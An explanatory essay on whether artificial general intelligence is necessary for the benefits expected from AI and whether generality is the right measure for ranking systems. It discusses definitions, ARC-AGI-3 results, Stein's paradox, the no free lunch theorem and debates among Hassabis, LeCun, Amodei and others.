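# Is artificial general intelligence necessary, and should AI systems be ranked by how general they are?

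## What "general" means, and the two questions at issue

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed definition, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). Even so, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they aim to build AGI, and researchers have drawn up scales that rank AI systems by the range of tasks they can do.

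People disagree about whether the benefits they hope for from AI, in medicine or science for example, require a general system. They also disagree about whether breadth of ability is the right basis for ranking AI systems. Both disputes depend on what "general" means, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a draft paper on military technology, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared arms races between states with fully automated weapons production. He used AGI to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems had to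 be able to replace people, but they did not have to be conscious or have any skill their application did not require.

The phrase spread only after other people came up with it again. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, but Peter Voss, in an interview published by Intel, remembers settling on the name together with Goertzel and Legg. In the preface to the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin distinguish the new field from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term.

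The name reflected some researchers' feeling that their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024). In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative because it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time, although the "narrow" work on games later helped AI as a whole. Goertzel's view was that no real system will ever be totally general, but some are more general than others.

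The leading systems of December 2026 are far more general than Deep Blue. A single model now takes on programming, scientific and office work, and can act as an agent, operating a computer to carry out a task from start to finish. Such models have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

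### Four senses of generality

**The range of tasks on offer.** *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if its users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. Microsoft 365, which bundles office and cloud services, is general in this sense. The definition does not depend on a system's inner workings, so a program that only recommends videos is specialised even if it has trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Similarly, a firm that sells one product is specialised even though it also keeps accounts and hires staff.

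The weak point of this definition is how it counts tasks. When a language model translates posts on a social network, its task could be labelled "social media", "translation", or "predicting the next fragment of text", and the label determines how general the model looks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that their definition is not fully rigorous. Measuring earnings instead does not help much. OpenAI and Microsoft privately tied the term AGI to how much a system earns, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that by that standard Google's advertising software is probably more general than any language model.

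**The ability to learn new tasks.** Other researchers care less about what a system can already do than about its adaptability, meaning how quickly and efficiently it learns new tasks. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is the best-known statement of this view. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI on two axes. One is whether the definition concerns doing tasks or learning them. The other is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

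ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of generality. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), the scoring penalises blind trial and error by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the AI's number and squaring the result. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 1%, not 10%. Doing well at one game doesn't guarantee that a system can learn another. The same article reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, guided by hand-crafted software, scored 97.1% on a game that the software's makers already knew but zero on an unfamiliar one.

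**Success across all computable environments.** In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent by how well it achieves its goals in every environment that a computer program could generate. These environments include chess, but also streams of digits that follow arbitrary rules and are of no interest to people. Legg and Hutter called this "universal" intelligence because they thought human intelligence was far too limited to be the standard. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the goal is unreachable because a finite amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves, in the limit, nothing for each. This is a good reason not to expect any physical machine to perform well everywhere, but it is a weaker objection to universality as a theoretical measure, since a formal measure can give some environments more weight than others.

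Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also distinguishes universal from general intelligence. He calls a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he counts the human brain as an example. Whether people are general is disputed.

One way to define "general" is by the range of human abilities. In 2025, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and split cognition into ten domains taken from a standard psychological model of human intelligence. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, scored 57%, according to Fortune (2026). Abilities that humans lack, such as a bat's echolocation, would not raise the score, however useful they might be.

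It is harder to decide whether "general" should include physical skill. The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. A scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 leaves physical tasks out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that leaving them out is a judgement about which tasks matter, and that the DeepMind researchers gave no reason for it.

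A single system can be general in one of these senses but not in another. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is plainly general in its range of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work among its strengths. Whether the model is general in its ability to learn depends on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model can carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long sessions. Under the second set of conditions, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In March 2026, every leading model had scored below 1%.

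No finite machine can be universal, including Astra. The games can't show whether Astra is as broad as a human. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it did not consider performance on games with fixed rules and closed-ended goals enough to call Astra an AGI.

A strong record on one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee adaptability either. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model from China, scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the task is to infer a fixed pattern from examples, and 5.81% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Low scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games the same summer it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI found that letting the model retain its reasoning and condense its history tripled its score. So a verdict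 on adaptability depends partly on whether the system being judged is the model alone or the model with its memory.

### Performance and autonomy

The number of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, set a new standard of accuracy in its field but does nothing else, so it is strong but not general. The 2023 DeepMind scale grades performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and separately marks each system as narrow or general. Scientific American reported that the researchers rated the ChatGPT of that time as general but only "emerging", because it was about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of tasks. They did not say how many tasks a system must do to count as general.

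Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps, and it is separate from generality. A chatbot that answers questions about law, cooking and physics, but acts only when asked, is general with very little autonomy. A thermostat runs without supervision but does only one task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also separates the two properties. It defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks, and treats agents that plan and act by themselves as one kind of general-purpose AI.

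Many definitions of AGI combine the properties. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which covers autonomy, performance and breadth, and includes a judgement about which work counts. The working definition in Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* also requires the system to run without active human help. Goertzel's early description included "autonomous self-control". The DeepMind scale does not require autonomy, as the writer Jasmine Sun notes in *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the definitions.

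The difference matters because arguments about AGI often use a premise about one property to support a conclusion about another. Someone who says that only AGI could run a laboratory overnight may be relying entirely on the need for autonomy, and a specialised system with enough autonomy might be able to do the job.

### Two separate questions

The question of necessity is whether people could get the benefits they hope for from AI without any general system. The answer depends on which benefits they want and what "general" means. If it means universal, general AI cannot be necessary for anything achievable, since nobody can build it. If it means able to do a wide range of tasks, the answer depends heavily on what counts as one system. A participant in Transpolitica's survey asked whether an AI that delegated much of its thinking to specialised programs would count as general. El-Mhamdi and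 colleagues point out that, in principle, any general capability is a composition of many specialised operations, because that is how computers work. Counting such composite systems as general makes it much easier to defend the claim that the benefits require general AI, but the claim is then little help in deciding what to build.

The yardstick question is whether generality is the right property for ranking or classifying AI systems. Alternatives include ranking them by adaptability and relational classification, which sorts systems by how they relate to people and to other AI systems, such as who directs whom and which decisions stay with a person. A yardstick serves a purpose, so a regulator worried about accidents and a company choosing software could reasonably want different ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no yardstick for intelligence is neutral, because calling something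 intelligent, like calling it healthy, is a value judgment as well as a description.

An answer to one question does not settle the other. A person could think general AI unnecessary and still want to rank systems by generality, perhaps because broad systems are harder to test. Another could believe that curing most diseases will take a general system, but still think the most useful thing to know about any system is how much control it leaves to its users. The two questions are easy to confuse because the same authors often address both. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, argue that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general, which concerns necessity, and also that the field should measure progress by speed of adaptation, which concerns how to compare systems.

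### Necessary, useful, cheapest, inevitable

General AI is *necessary* for a benefit if nothing else can deliver that benefit. It is *useful* if it helps, *cheapest* if it delivers the benefit at a lower cost than the alternatives, and *inevitable* if someone will build it whether or not anyone needs it. People on both sides switch from one of these words to another as they argue.

AlphaFold brought a large scientific benefit without being general, so general AI was not necessary for that benefit. This single success does not show whether other benefits need a general system, or whether a general system would have predicted protein shapes at lower cost.

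Stein's paradox is a result in statistics about estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data. Under standard assumptions, a method that uses all the data together has a lower expected total squared error than the ordinary method of estimating each quantity from its own data, whatever the true values are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialised systems, accept this as a serious argument for learning from broad data, but they reply that the more accurate, pooled method may need significantly more computation. Neither point shows that pooling is necessary, because that would require showing that the separate estimates are too poor to use.

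Price changes can also affect whether a general model is cheaper than the alternatives, but not whether it is necessary. A company that buys one general model because it costs less than ten specialised ones has a good reason to do so, but only until the specialised ones become cheaper.

Inevitability is the easiest to mistake for necessity, because people can express either by saying "we will have to have it". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two positions. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, holds that AI research increasingly done by AI tools could reach superhuman intelligence without any goal-driven agent, and has outlined a way to keep AI systems specialised. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern reply that the incentives to give a specialised tool more general abilities will be too strong, especially among competing organisations,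 because the tool becomes more useful with each task people hand over to it. These views are compatible, since Drexler describes what is possible and Bostrom and Gwern predict what competitors will do. Evidence of commercial pressure towards general systems therefore supports Bostrom and Gwern, but does not show that the benefits depend on such systems.

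## The case that the benefits require general AI

Companies pursuing AGI mostly want it for the benefits they expect it to bring to science, medicine and the economy, and rarely present generality as good in itself. To show that these benefits require general AI, they have to explain why a collection of specialised tools would not be enough.

When Demis Hassabis and his colleagues looked for investors for DeepMind in 2010, their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis recalled this in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell 2026). By "everything else" he mainly meant the big questions of science, which he thought were too numerous for anyone to tackle in a lifetime without new tools. People could apply a sufficiently general learning system to almost any of them.

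OpenAI has put less stress on AGI lately, but it is still a goal. Euronews (2026) reports that AGI dominated the company's 2018 charter but is only one part of a wider programme in its 2026 principles. In *Three Observations* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman described AGI as the next in a series of tools that includes electricity, the computer and the internet. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki say they want to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They add that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

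In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to saying that the benefits require a general system. He thinks AI in biology should be seen as a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and directing experiments, rather than as a way of analysing data. His reason is that roughly one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

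Amodei's argument about biology is a good argument that data analysis is not enough, but a weaker one for AGI. His definition of "powerful AI" includes writing extremely good novels, which the biology argument doesn't require. A system that could read papers, write code, plan experiments and instruct technicians would be broad, but only as broad as one profession. Amodei also allows that powerful AI might consist of several interacting models, which would make it a composite system. He expects some delays to remain however intelligent the system is, because cells take time to grow and trials on people can take years.

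Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. If so, systems that fall well short of AGI could bring large benefits.

### Pooled learning

Developers train general models on many kinds of data because this has worked very well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this success may be an instance of Stein's paradox, in which pooling data on unrelated quantities lowers the total error of the estimates.

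Suppose someone measures ten unrelated quantities once each. The measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, so the expected total is 10, whatever the true values are.

The James-Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961, uses the same ten measurements differently. It adds up their squares to get a number S, and then multiplies every measurement by the same factor:

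estimate = (1 − 8/S) × measurement

The 8 is the number of quantities minus two. Because S is calculated from all ten measurements, the estimate of each quantity also depends on the other nine measurements. The method works because random errors make the measurements too large as a group. On average, S exceeds the sum of the squared true values by 10, and pulling the measurements towards zero corrects for some of this.

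The expected total squared error of the new estimates is 10 − 64 × E(1/S), where E(1/S) is the average value of 1/S. If all ten true values are zero, E(1/S) is 1/8 and the total is 10 − 8 = 2, a fifth of what separate estimation gives. The advantage shrinks as the true values move away from zero. If each of them is 1, the total is about 6.2. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *Stein's Paradox*, the total in general starts at 2 and rises towards the number of quantities, but never reaches it.

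This guarantee covers only the sum of the errors, and the estimate of a single quantity may get worse. Suppose that nine of the true values are zero and the tenth is 5. The expected total is then about 8, still better than 10. But the estimator pulls the tenth measurement roughly a quarter of the way to zero, which raises the expected squared error for that quantity from 1 to about 2.7. In a well-known application to baseball, statisticians pulled the early-season batting averages of 18 players towards the group average. This improves the estimates overall, but it can underrate a player who really is exceptional.

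So pooling is useful to someone who cares about total performance over many tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will help a hospital that needs one kind of scan read as accurately as possible. The theorem is also only about how to learn, so a company could train on pooled data and still sell ten specialised products. And since the theorem assumes a very simple model of measurement error, it is at most an analogy for training neural networks.

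Pooling data may need extra computation, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes the data are safe to learn from. Recommendation software, for example, predicts a person's tastes much more accurately if it also learns from people with similar tastes, but this lets fake accounts influence what billions of people see. Pooled data also make it easier to identify anonymous people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that scientists have not pooled everything either, since researchers have organised themselves into specialised communities.

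### Breadth as a by-product of scale

Another argument is that the way developers now train AI will produce general systems, whether or not anyone sets out to build them. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei explained this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel using two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which was a rough version of linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task.

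Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. Patel was puzzled that companies build exercises to teach models to use Excel or Slack if models will soon learn on the job as people do. Amodei answered that Anthropic varies its exercises to get the model to generalise to things it has not practised, as with text, and is not trying to cover every skill.

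In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei makes the broader claim that with more computing power and more training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill developers can measure. Pachocki likewise describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and the results sometimes surprise them.

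If this is right, broad systems are inevitable as long as developers keep training large models on varied data. But developers choose to use varied data. OpenAI's researchers collected the web pages for GPT-2, and Amodei lists a broad distribution of data among the few things that matter in training. Developers can also focus a model on a particular field. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research specifically, but has given priority to automating research on AI.

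Even if general systems were certain to arrive, that would not make them desirable. Hassabis, who heads a leading AGI laboratory, said at Stanford that he would have preferred scientists to build AGI slowly in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but in the meantime specialised systems like AlphaFold would have kept delivering benefits, including cures for diseases. He said this did not happen because language models worked surprisingly well and chatbots turned AI into a commercial race. So he does not think people had to wait for AGI to get many of the benefits, though he still wants it for the deepest questions in science.

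### One solver instead of a thousand

Part of the argument for DeepMind's two-step plan is cost. A thousand specialised systems would each need their own training data, testing and maintenance, so it might be cheaper to build one system that can do everything.

Whether a general system is cheaper than a set of specialised ones depends on how people use it. Suppose a general system costs G to build and g per use, and each of n specialised systems costs s to build and c per use. For Q uses, the general system is cheaper if G + gQ is less than ns + cQ. A long list of rarely needed tasks makes n large and Q small, which favours the general system. If a few tasks come up billions of times, as spam filtering does, even a small saving per use can pay for specialised systems. The argument can therefore show at most that a general system is cheapest under some conditions.

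The calculation should also include the work of making the system safe. A single system that is brilliant at technical problems but pursues the wrong goals could do more harm than many limited tools. Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

DeepMind started on the second step before finishing the first. It began work on AlphaFold straight after its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it reused much of the approach. Both programs learn patterns that narrow down an enormous number of possibilities, whether moves in a game or shapes of a protein. So DeepMind carried a general method, and the people who understood it, over from Go to biology without needing a single system that could do both jobs.

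The method suits only some problems. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss the three conditions that DeepMind looks for: a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding met all three. DeepMind had about 150,000 known structures to learn from and could draw an objective from physics. Choosing which question to investigate, which Hassabis calls the hardest part of science, lacks a clear objective because nobody can write down a score for a good question.

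The case for a general solver is much stronger when the task is choosing good questions, since it is unclear how anyone would train a specialised system to do that. But people can choose the questions. Hassabis expects human experts to supply the hypotheses for the next decade or so, with AI as a tool that makes them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He also accepts that every finite system has to specialise to some degree, because of a mathematical result called the no free lunch theorem.

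### Problems that nobody has foreseen

Developers can only build specialised systems for problems they know about. Hassabis points out that human minds evolved for hunting and gathering, but people later used them to invent the scientific method, jets and computers. A designer who had equipped those minds only for hunting and gathering would have left out the abilities that later mattered most.

It would be hard to order a specialised tool for finding connections between fields, because whoever ordered it would need some idea of which fields to connect. Hassabis expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant subjects. Wood (2024), in *For Beneficial General Intelligence, good intentions aren't enough!*, gives medicine as an example. People have collected enormous amounts of biological and medical data, but cannot put it together well enough to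 find cures for cancer or dementia. Wood thinks AGI may find general connections that people have missed.

However, this argument supports adaptability more than breadth. Hunter-gatherers could not do physics, but their descendants could learn it. Modern science took many generations of people, who divided the work and built instruments to extend what they could do. This history is good evidence that somebody has to be able to learn new things, but people already can. A machine has to be a general learner only if people with specialised tools would be too slow.

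Generality, in the sense of adaptability, could be necessary when a problem is both new and urgent. AlphaFold took about four years from the start of the project to a solution. That was fast for a problem that had been open for fifty years, but it would be far too slow in an epidemic caused by an unknown virus. A system that can learn a new problem at once may be the only thing that helps in time. For less urgent problems, generality is useful because it saves people from starting again each time.

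Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is also about unforeseen threats. He thinks defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue AI agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection against other people's AI. This could make advanced AI necessary for safety, but only because others have it, so the argument does not explain why anyone needed it in the first place. It also supports building AI that is good at defence more directly than building AI that is general. Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

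### Contracts and hand-offs

One explanation economists give for why some companies make their own parts instead of buying them is that contracts are expensive. If a manufacturer cannot say in advance exactly what it will need from a supplier, owning the supplier may be easier. El-Mhamdi and colleagues review the research and find some support for this explanation. Studies of the chemical industry fit theories that stress imperfect information and transaction costs. In the Swiss electricity sector, companies that combined several stages of the business coordinated their investments better and had less financial risk.

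Separate AI systems have a similar problem. Suppose one system picks a target for a new drug, another designs the molecule and a third plans the experiments. Somebody has to decide what information passes between them. The system that plans the experiments may need the reasons the target looked promising and any remaining doubts, which are hard to fit into a standard form. A single system that handles the whole project could avoid losing much of this information. This is probably the best reason to want Amodei's virtual biologist rather than a set of laboratory tools.

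Hand-offs make specialised systems more expensive and less reliable, so the argument supports the claim that a general system is useful and sometimes cheapest. To show that a general system is necessary, defenders of the argument would need to find valuable work that nobody can divide without ruining it. The studies of companies do not identify such work. They are also about putting several steps under one owner, which does not require putting them inside one machine. An AI company could own all the specialised systems in a chain and design them to fit together, much as Apple makes both the hardware and the operating system of its phones.

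Integration also has drawbacks, many of which affect customers. It can give one company a great deal of market power, which is why there have been repeated calls for antitrust action against technology firms. It can also spread the damage when something goes wrong. In 2023, foreign attackers broke into Microsoft's cloud-based email service and compromised several US institutions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the breach may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers, because its cloud services are so closely connected that even someone who uses only a few of them is exposed. They accept that a country in a tense geopolitical situation might reasonably want to control a whole supply chain to be more independent. However, an integrated system can make everyone else more dependent on its owner.

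## The case that generality is useful but not required

A general system may save money and avoid awkward hand-offs, but it may not be the only way to get the benefits. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that humans are specialised yet very useful, so an AI doesn't have to be general to be very useful either.

### Are people general?

People seem general because an ordinary educated adult can plan, walk, handle tools, think abstractly and recognise objects, and because people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both arguments are circular, because each defines generality by the range of human abilities and then concludes that humans are general. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice how much else they are bad at. One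 sign of this is Moravec's paradox, in which walking, which is easy for people, is much harder for machines than chess, which people find hard.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen loses to computer programs, and programs that strong are no longer particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people. LeCun argues that people play worse than computers because human memory is too small. If each side has about 30 legal moves, the next two moves by each player can go about 810,000 ways (30 × 30 × 30 × 30), and a computer can search far more of them than a person can.

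However, the example is about how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn. Unlike the program that beats him, Carlsen could also learn to drive a lorry or keep accounts. Goldfeder and colleagues might answer that people learn most tasks only to a low level. But that compares people with machines built for one task each, and by that standard no single system, human or artificial, is likely to count as general.

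LeCun had started a public quarrel about this in December 2025 on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast that his co-author Ravid Shwartz-Ziv hosts with Allen Roush. He said that general intelligence does not exist and that people's belief in their own generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers the brain general because it could in theory learn anything computable, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory). He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports.

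Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper two months later. They deny having confused the two ideas, because they think people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both arguments would imply that a home computer from the 1980s is a general learner, because it is also a Turing machine, apart from its limited memory. It can run any program that fits, but it doesn't learn anything unless somebody writes a program for learning. So the ability to carry out any computation is not enough to make something a general learner.

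Counting all possible problems doesn't help much either. Ten yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer to every combination. That number has 309 digits. Almost all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would have a reason to learn, and no brain or machine could store more than a tiny fraction of them. By this measure, people, AlphaFold and GPT-6 Astra all score practically zero, although they obviously differ in range.

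Most people who talk about AGI mean something less demanding. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, because no individual person has either. In Erika Johnson's article for UC San Diego, Chen says current language models are generally intelligent to the extent that individual people are.

The argument from human usefulness depends on what "general" means. If it means universal, the argument works, but hardly anyone thinks that medicine or science needs a universal system. If it means about as broad as a person, then humans are general and can't be an example of something useful that isn't. An AI company could agree that humans are specialised and keep building a machine with the same range of abilities.

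Human division of labour is good evidence that specialists can achieve together what none of them could alone. Hospitals replace heart valves every day, for example, though no one is a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a heart valve engineer. But human specialists also share a language and a great deal of everyday knowledge, which lets them explain their work to each other and notice when something has gone wrong. Narrow AI systems might lack that shared language and knowledge.

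### The no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument for specialisation that relies on the no free lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997 for methods that search for the best solution to a problem. A closely related result, which is easier to follow, is that every method of prediction does equally well on cases it has not seen when its performance is averaged over all possible worlds, weighted equally.

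Suppose a system has to predict two unseen yes-or-no answers. There are four possible pairs of answers and four possible pairs of guesses. The table shows the number of correct guesses for each combination.

| True answers | Guess yes, yes | Guess yes, no | Guess no, yes | Guess no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
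| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Every pair of guesses, whether made by a brilliant scientist or by flipping a coin, gets one answer out of two right on average, or 50%. This is true even if the system has already seen a thousand answers and all of them were "yes", because those answers are compatible with all four possibilities and the theorem gives each possibility the same weight.

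In the real world, some possibilities are much more likely than others. Suppose that after a thousand "yes" answers, the chance that the next two are also "yes" is 70%, and each of the other three possibilities has a 10% chance. A system that expects the pattern to continue guesses "yes, yes" and gets 80% of the answers right on average, because the pattern usually does continue. Guessing "no, no" gets 20%, and either mixed guess gets 50%.

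The theorem supports Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that a learner can do better than chance only if it makes assumptions that fit its problems, but it does not show that specialists beat generalists. A program that specialises in proteins also scores 50% when all possible worlds count equally. It does better in this world because real proteins follow regularities. A broader system can learn those regularities too, and it may benefit from others that hold in many fields, such as the rules of arithmetic or that causes come before effects.

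Whether general systems are needed depends on how much performance a system loses as its range grows. *Orthogonality is expensive*, which summarises an argument by the blogger Beren, describes this as a trade-off curve with fully general systems at one end. A steep curve may lead to a large number of highly specialised systems, and a shallow one to one or several general systems. Beren attributes the trade-off to no free lunch theorems, but they don't determine how steep the curve is for the tasks people care about, which depends on the tasks and the training methods.

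### Limited resources and negative transfer

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because energy is limited, whatever a system uses on one task is not available for another, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. They present this as another way of putting the no free lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem would hold even for a computer with unlimited energy.

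An earlier essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, also favours narrow systems, but it describes how breadth could save effort. A single AGI could keep adding skills and compress what it knows by finding parallels between them. The two obstacles are "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning something new wipes out old skills, and the difficulty of extracting causal relationships from observations. How much effort an AI could save by learning tasks together depends on how much they have in common.

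Suppose that learning any one of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, of which 60 go toward skills that all ten tasks require, such as understanding written instructions. Training ten systems separately takes 1,000 units. Training one system on all ten tasks takes 60 + 10 × 40 = 460. But a developer could also train one system on the shared skills, make ten copies and train each copy for one task, which also takes 460 units and produces ten specialists. So the reduction comes from doing the shared training once, and doesn't require the finished system to be general.

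Sharing can also cause negative transfer, where learning one task makes a system worse at another. This can happen because two tasks may require opposite changes to the same parameter during training. In the simplest case, a system has a single parameter w, and its error is (w − 1)² on the first task and (w + 1)² on the second. The first task is best served by w = 1 and the second by w = −1. A system trained equally on both settles at w = 0, where the opposing changes cancel out, and has an error of 1 on each task, while two separate systems would have no error.

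The conflict disappears if the combined system has two parameters and uses the right one for each task. Many large language models do something similar by sending each piece of text through only some of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues think engineers who use this design are acknowledging that specialisation works better. They think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it becomes specialised internally.

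That exception weakens the argument considerably. A model with specialised parts can still perform hundreds of different tasks for its users, and its developers can add more parts when tasks conflict. The extra parts cost money, so negative transfer is a reason to expect broad systems to be more expensive, but not a reason to think they can't match specialists.

The first of Goldfeder and colleagues' two further arguments from limited resources is about planning, which means finding a series of actions that leads to a goal. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are more than a billion possible situations, and each additional fact doubles that number. In the worst case, the search becomes hopeless. An agent that deals with only one kind of environment can use shortcuts that work there. This is a good reason not to expect one efficient planner for every imaginable environment, but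 Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is often possible in practice. A broad system could also recognise what kind of problem it has and choose a suitable shortcut.

The second argument is an analogy with evolution and markets. An animal adapted to many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them, and firms that perform too badly go out of business. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise expect customers to abandon AI systems that are too expensive or unreliable for the job. But someone with fifty small jobs a week may well prefer one assistant that does them all adequately to the best tool for each.

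A common objection to specialised AI is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 2019. Over the history of AI, methods that use increasing computing power have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton, but they distinguish knowledge of a subject from concentration on it. They expect that as computers improve, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but that the program will still do better if it works only on proteins. The distinction is sound, but it leaves open how large the advantage of concentrating is.

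### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They object to long lists of tests because the number of possible skills is practically unlimited. They also don't want human performance to be the standard, since machines can surpass people without imitating them.

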